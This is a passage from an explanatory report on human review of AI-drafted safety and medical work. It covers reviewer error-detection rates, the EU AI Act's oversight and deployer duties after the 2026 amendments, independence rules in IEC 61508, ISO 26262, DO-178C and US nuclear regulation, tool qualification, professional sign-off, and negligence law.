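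To make these comparisons, an organisation should measure unaided performance before it introduces AI, because skills may fade later. It can then randomly assign some tasks to people working without AI. Stein recommends regular exercises like this to maintain skills and to judge the quality of AI-assisted review. Staff can do them only if they still have the data, tools and procedures to work without AI.

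Reviewers may have missed more errors before AI than managers expect. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a review of earlier research in which software inspections found an average of 57% of defects. Reviewers who catch 60% of the defects in AI-written code may therefore be doing as well as inspectors did before AI.

Buser and colleagues' study shows that this kind of measurement can be published, although it does not name the airport. Organisations that use AI often measure other things, as in the NRC's plan and the AUMOVIO pilot. An organisation that publishes a 79% detection rate may look worse than one that reports only that a person approved every document, even if the first organisation's reviewers catch more errors.

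## What do laws and safety standards require of reviewers?

Most safety standards require a second person to check critical work. They define that person's independence by job and employer, and pay little attention to whether the reviewer and the author use the same tools. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, but it probably does not cover a general-purpose LLM that an engineer uses to draft a hazard analysis. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

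### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives it after amendments in July 2026, is mostly about design. Companies must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
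- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because people who are aware of it can still show it. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm. Article 14 does not define "separately", so two officers who look at the same suggested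 match on the same screen, one after the other, might satisfy the rule even though they rely on the same information. Article 14 has no two-person rule for medical diagnosis or industrial safety.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties that organisations using high-risk systems have of their own. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article does not mention time for review, although "support" could include it. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have met the oversight duty. A chart shows who is responsible, but not how long that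 person has to read a document.

These duties are not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, most high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026. The delay gives companies time to prepare while standards bodies finish the technical standards, but it postpones the duty to train overseers and give them authority.

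### Does the AI Act cover a general drafting tool?

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act probably don't cover an engineer who uses an ordinary LLM to draft a safety document, because both apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is that its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act.

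Suppose the elder-care robot has an AI camera system that stops the arm when a person comes close. That system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The guidelines give a similar example for industrial robots. The European Commission treats a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. The LLM that drafted the robot's hazard analysis would therefore not be a safety component, even if it omitted a hazard that later killed a resident.

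If the robot counts as machinery, Article 14 may not apply directly to its camera system either. White & Case reports that the July amendments removed machinery from the products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules. Separate legislation will set requirements for machinery, as it will for cars and aircraft. According to the draft guidelines, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in this group, and Article 14 is not one of them.

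The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as one if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. This change applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

The position of doctors is less certain. Software sold for diagnosis is often a medical device, which can make it high-risk, but a general chatbot is harder to classify. The draft guidelines treat a company as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes the excluded use. A chatbot whose advertisements show it diagnosing patients might count as high-risk, but it would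 also have to meet the conditions for regulated medical devices.

A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis may also take on the duties of the company that made it, including the design duty in Article 14, if the change makes the chatbot high-risk. It is less clear what happens when one doctor asks an ordinary chatbot about one patient. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how users can take on a maker's duties. The current draft is not binding and predates the final amendments. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

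One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary drafting tools. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who work with it. Before July they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, so the duty is now weaker.

An organisation needs more than its staff's own ratings to know whether they are competent. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies with 2,765 participants and found a correlation of only 0.055 between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their test scores. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.047 to 0.156, includes zero. The exact figure is unreliable because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest contains an unexplained statistical inconsistency. Good tests of general AI knowledge exist, but Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise an AI agent, such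 as limiting its permissions, recovering from its mistakes and keeping review separate from authorship.

### What do the older standards mean by independence?

The table summarises four older standards that require independent checks.

| Standard | Field | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | An independent person, department or organisation, depending on the level of risk |
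| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | For lower risks, a person other than the author; for the highest risks, someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |
| Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 | US nuclear plants | Someone other than the original designer, who may work for the same organisation |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | For the objectives that require independence, someone other than the developer, or a tool that does an equivalent check |

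These rules address authors' tendency to overlook their own mistakes and the pressure that managers who want to release a product may put on the people who check it. The rules in the table do not treat sharing an AI tool as a loss of independence between author and reviewer. An assessor from another company could ask the LLM that drafted the robot's hazard table to look for gaps in it and still meet the highest level of independence in IEC 61508.

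The standards give some support to an assessor who objects to an author and a reviewer using the same LLM. The nuclear rule lists design reviews, alternative calculations and tests as ways to verify a design. A reviewer who recalculates a result by another method does not depend on the author's tool, but a company can choose a design review instead. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider common-cause failures in the safety system itself, but it does not require anyone to consider whether two engineers who share an LLM could make the same mistake.

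### When does a tool need its own approval?

Under DO-178C, finding an AI's errors can depend entirely on the human check. A development team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that it is reliable enough for its job. If a programmer has an LLM write flight-control code and the team verifies all of it as prescribed, the LLM needs no qualification.

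This rule is sensible in many ways. AI-written code goes through the same process as human-written code, including reviews and tests against the requirements. A team that catches every error doesn't need to know how often the tool makes them. But the rule depends on reviewers finding an LLM's errors as readily as a colleague's, and still having time to look for them when the LLM produces far more code.

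If the reviewer asks the same LLM to summarise the code before reading it, the reviewer still performs the whole review, so the LLM replaces no required step and again needs no qualification. Each use is acceptable separately, but together they could let the same mistake through twice. The team would have to qualify the LLM only if it replaced part of the review. Qualifying it would be hard because it can answer the same request in different ways.

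ISO 26262 has a similar arrangement for cars. A company considers whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error. If the company is highly confident that the process would do so, the tool needs no qualification. A company could base that confidence partly on human review without measuring how many errors its reviewers find.

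An LLM that drafts hazard analyses might face even less scrutiny. IEC 61508 sorts software tools by their effect on the code that runs in the safety system. Its lowest class includes text editors and requirements tools that generate no code. A company could argue that an LLM that only writes a hazard table belongs in that class, but a hazard missing from the table could leave the finished system without a safeguard.

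### Do newer rules close the gap?

Several newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems, but its recommendations are not compulsory. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI and functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI-controlled machine, and using AI to design safety functions. An LLM that drafts the robot's hazard analysis is closest to the last of these.

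Aviation regulators have concentrated on AI in aircraft and air traffic operations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts applications by how much authority people keep, from AI that assists a person, through teams of people and AI, to advanced automation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed guidance on making such systems trustworthy. This work mostly concerns people who work with a running system, such as pilots and controllers. An engineer who uses an LLM to write a safety report still works mainly under the older rules about verification and tools.

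Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely primarily on them. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography tools remain medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

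The exemption depends on whether clinicians could check a recommendation, not on whether they do or how many wrong recommendations they catch. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations made little difference to how far clinicians followed a biased model, although that model read X-rays and could not have qualified for this exemption. A tool might therefore avoid device regulation because clinicians can review its recommendations, even if they rarely notice its mistakes.

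### What does a signature commit a professional to?

Professional rules generally hold the person who signs responsible, whatever tool produced the draft. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents "not prepared under their direction and control". In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI in patients' care.

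It is unclear when an LLM's draft counts as work under an engineer's direction and control. An engineer who chose the method, supplied the design documents and searched independently for hazards has a strong case that it does. An engineer who asked for a hazard table, corrected a few rows and signed it has a much weaker case, even if the two tables are identical. The rule could give engineers a professional reason to refuse a draft they have had no time to study, but it also makes them the obvious people to blame if they sign under pressure.

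### Do oversight rules put the blame on the wrong person?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. He argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before anyone has to supervise it.

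Others argue that the person who supervises also gets the blame. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, describes users as potential "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the phrase, which compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

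The report concerns AI agents and draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check, and researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's method. Anyone who had signed off on the numbers alone would have been responsible for a method they had not seen.

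Checking the method behind AI-generated work can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. The log of an agent's week-long safety analysis would probably be far longer, and an engineer whose employer allowed an hour to review it could do little more than sign it.

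### How would a court decide who was careless?

The legal argument is easiest to follow through the rule of negligence that some American courts use, the Learned Hand formula. A person or company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a second, independent hazard analysis of the robot would cost $30,000 and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that causes $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so a company that skipped the analysis would be negligent.

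Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula fails when nobody can perform the check. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns in scans that people cannot, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify its findings. The burden of checking, *B*, is then effectively infinite, so under the formula failing to check is not negligent. In practice, though, Htin expects courts to infer from the accident itself that someone was careless.

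This problem is smaller for AI-drafted documents. An engineer can search for the robot's hazards without the AI, and a court can estimate how many working hours that would take. The formula could then count against an employer that did not give the engineer those hours, rather than against the engineer.

Htin's main example of misplaced blame is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin treats the driver's inattention as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that rarely fails, but it is also reasonable to hold the driver partly responsible. Document reviewers have less excuse than the driver because they can stop and reread, though they may have more when a document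 omits a hazard, since nothing on the page draws their attention to it.

Social workers who use risk-scoring software can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, or for enforcing bias if they follow a biased score. An engineer who deletes a false hazard identified by an AI, or accepts the AI's low severity rating, could face similar blame after an accident.

Htin would keep negligence law but give companies more specific duties. Organisations that use AI would have to train staff on how it fails and design the work around people's limits, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained accident unless they could show they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both groups would have to monitor the system and report failures. Texas already protects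 some developers who follow such a standard. Under Htin's approach, though, a company could follow a standard, keep excellent records, and still never find out how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Can better duties make review meaningful?

Oversight rules may still be useful despite this criticism. A law can also place duties on the employer, who decides how long a review takes and whether the reviewer can delay a release. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight, and specify who can stop an agent, inspect its records or require it to repeat the work. They also want customers to make access to a supplier's logs a condition of buying an AI system. Article 26 already requires training and authority, though only for high-risk systems, and a regulator could interpret its reference to "support" as including enough time.

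These duties are unlikely to be equally effective. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training alone may achieve little. Time and authority more directly affect what a reviewer can do, but they cost more, and nobody has tested whether a legal duty to provide them leads reviewers to find more errors. Passi and Singh based their recommendations on observation and interviews, and did not measure this either.

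In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that human review in government could become "procedural theater". In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on AI that gave them direct answers, and then noticed fewer of its errors, even obvious ones. Spatola therefore recommends checking whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and whether their job leaves them enough time for scrutiny. The article is about American public agencies, but a hospital or an engineering company could use the same checks.

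Regulators would still have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button, a training certificate and the authority to reject a draft. Where there is enough work to test, a trial with deliberately planted errors can measure how many the reviewer catches. A regulator could reasonably require detection rates from a large hospital, but ask a small robot company to show that an engineer searched for hazards before seeing the AI's list and that the outside assessor did not rely on the same LLM.
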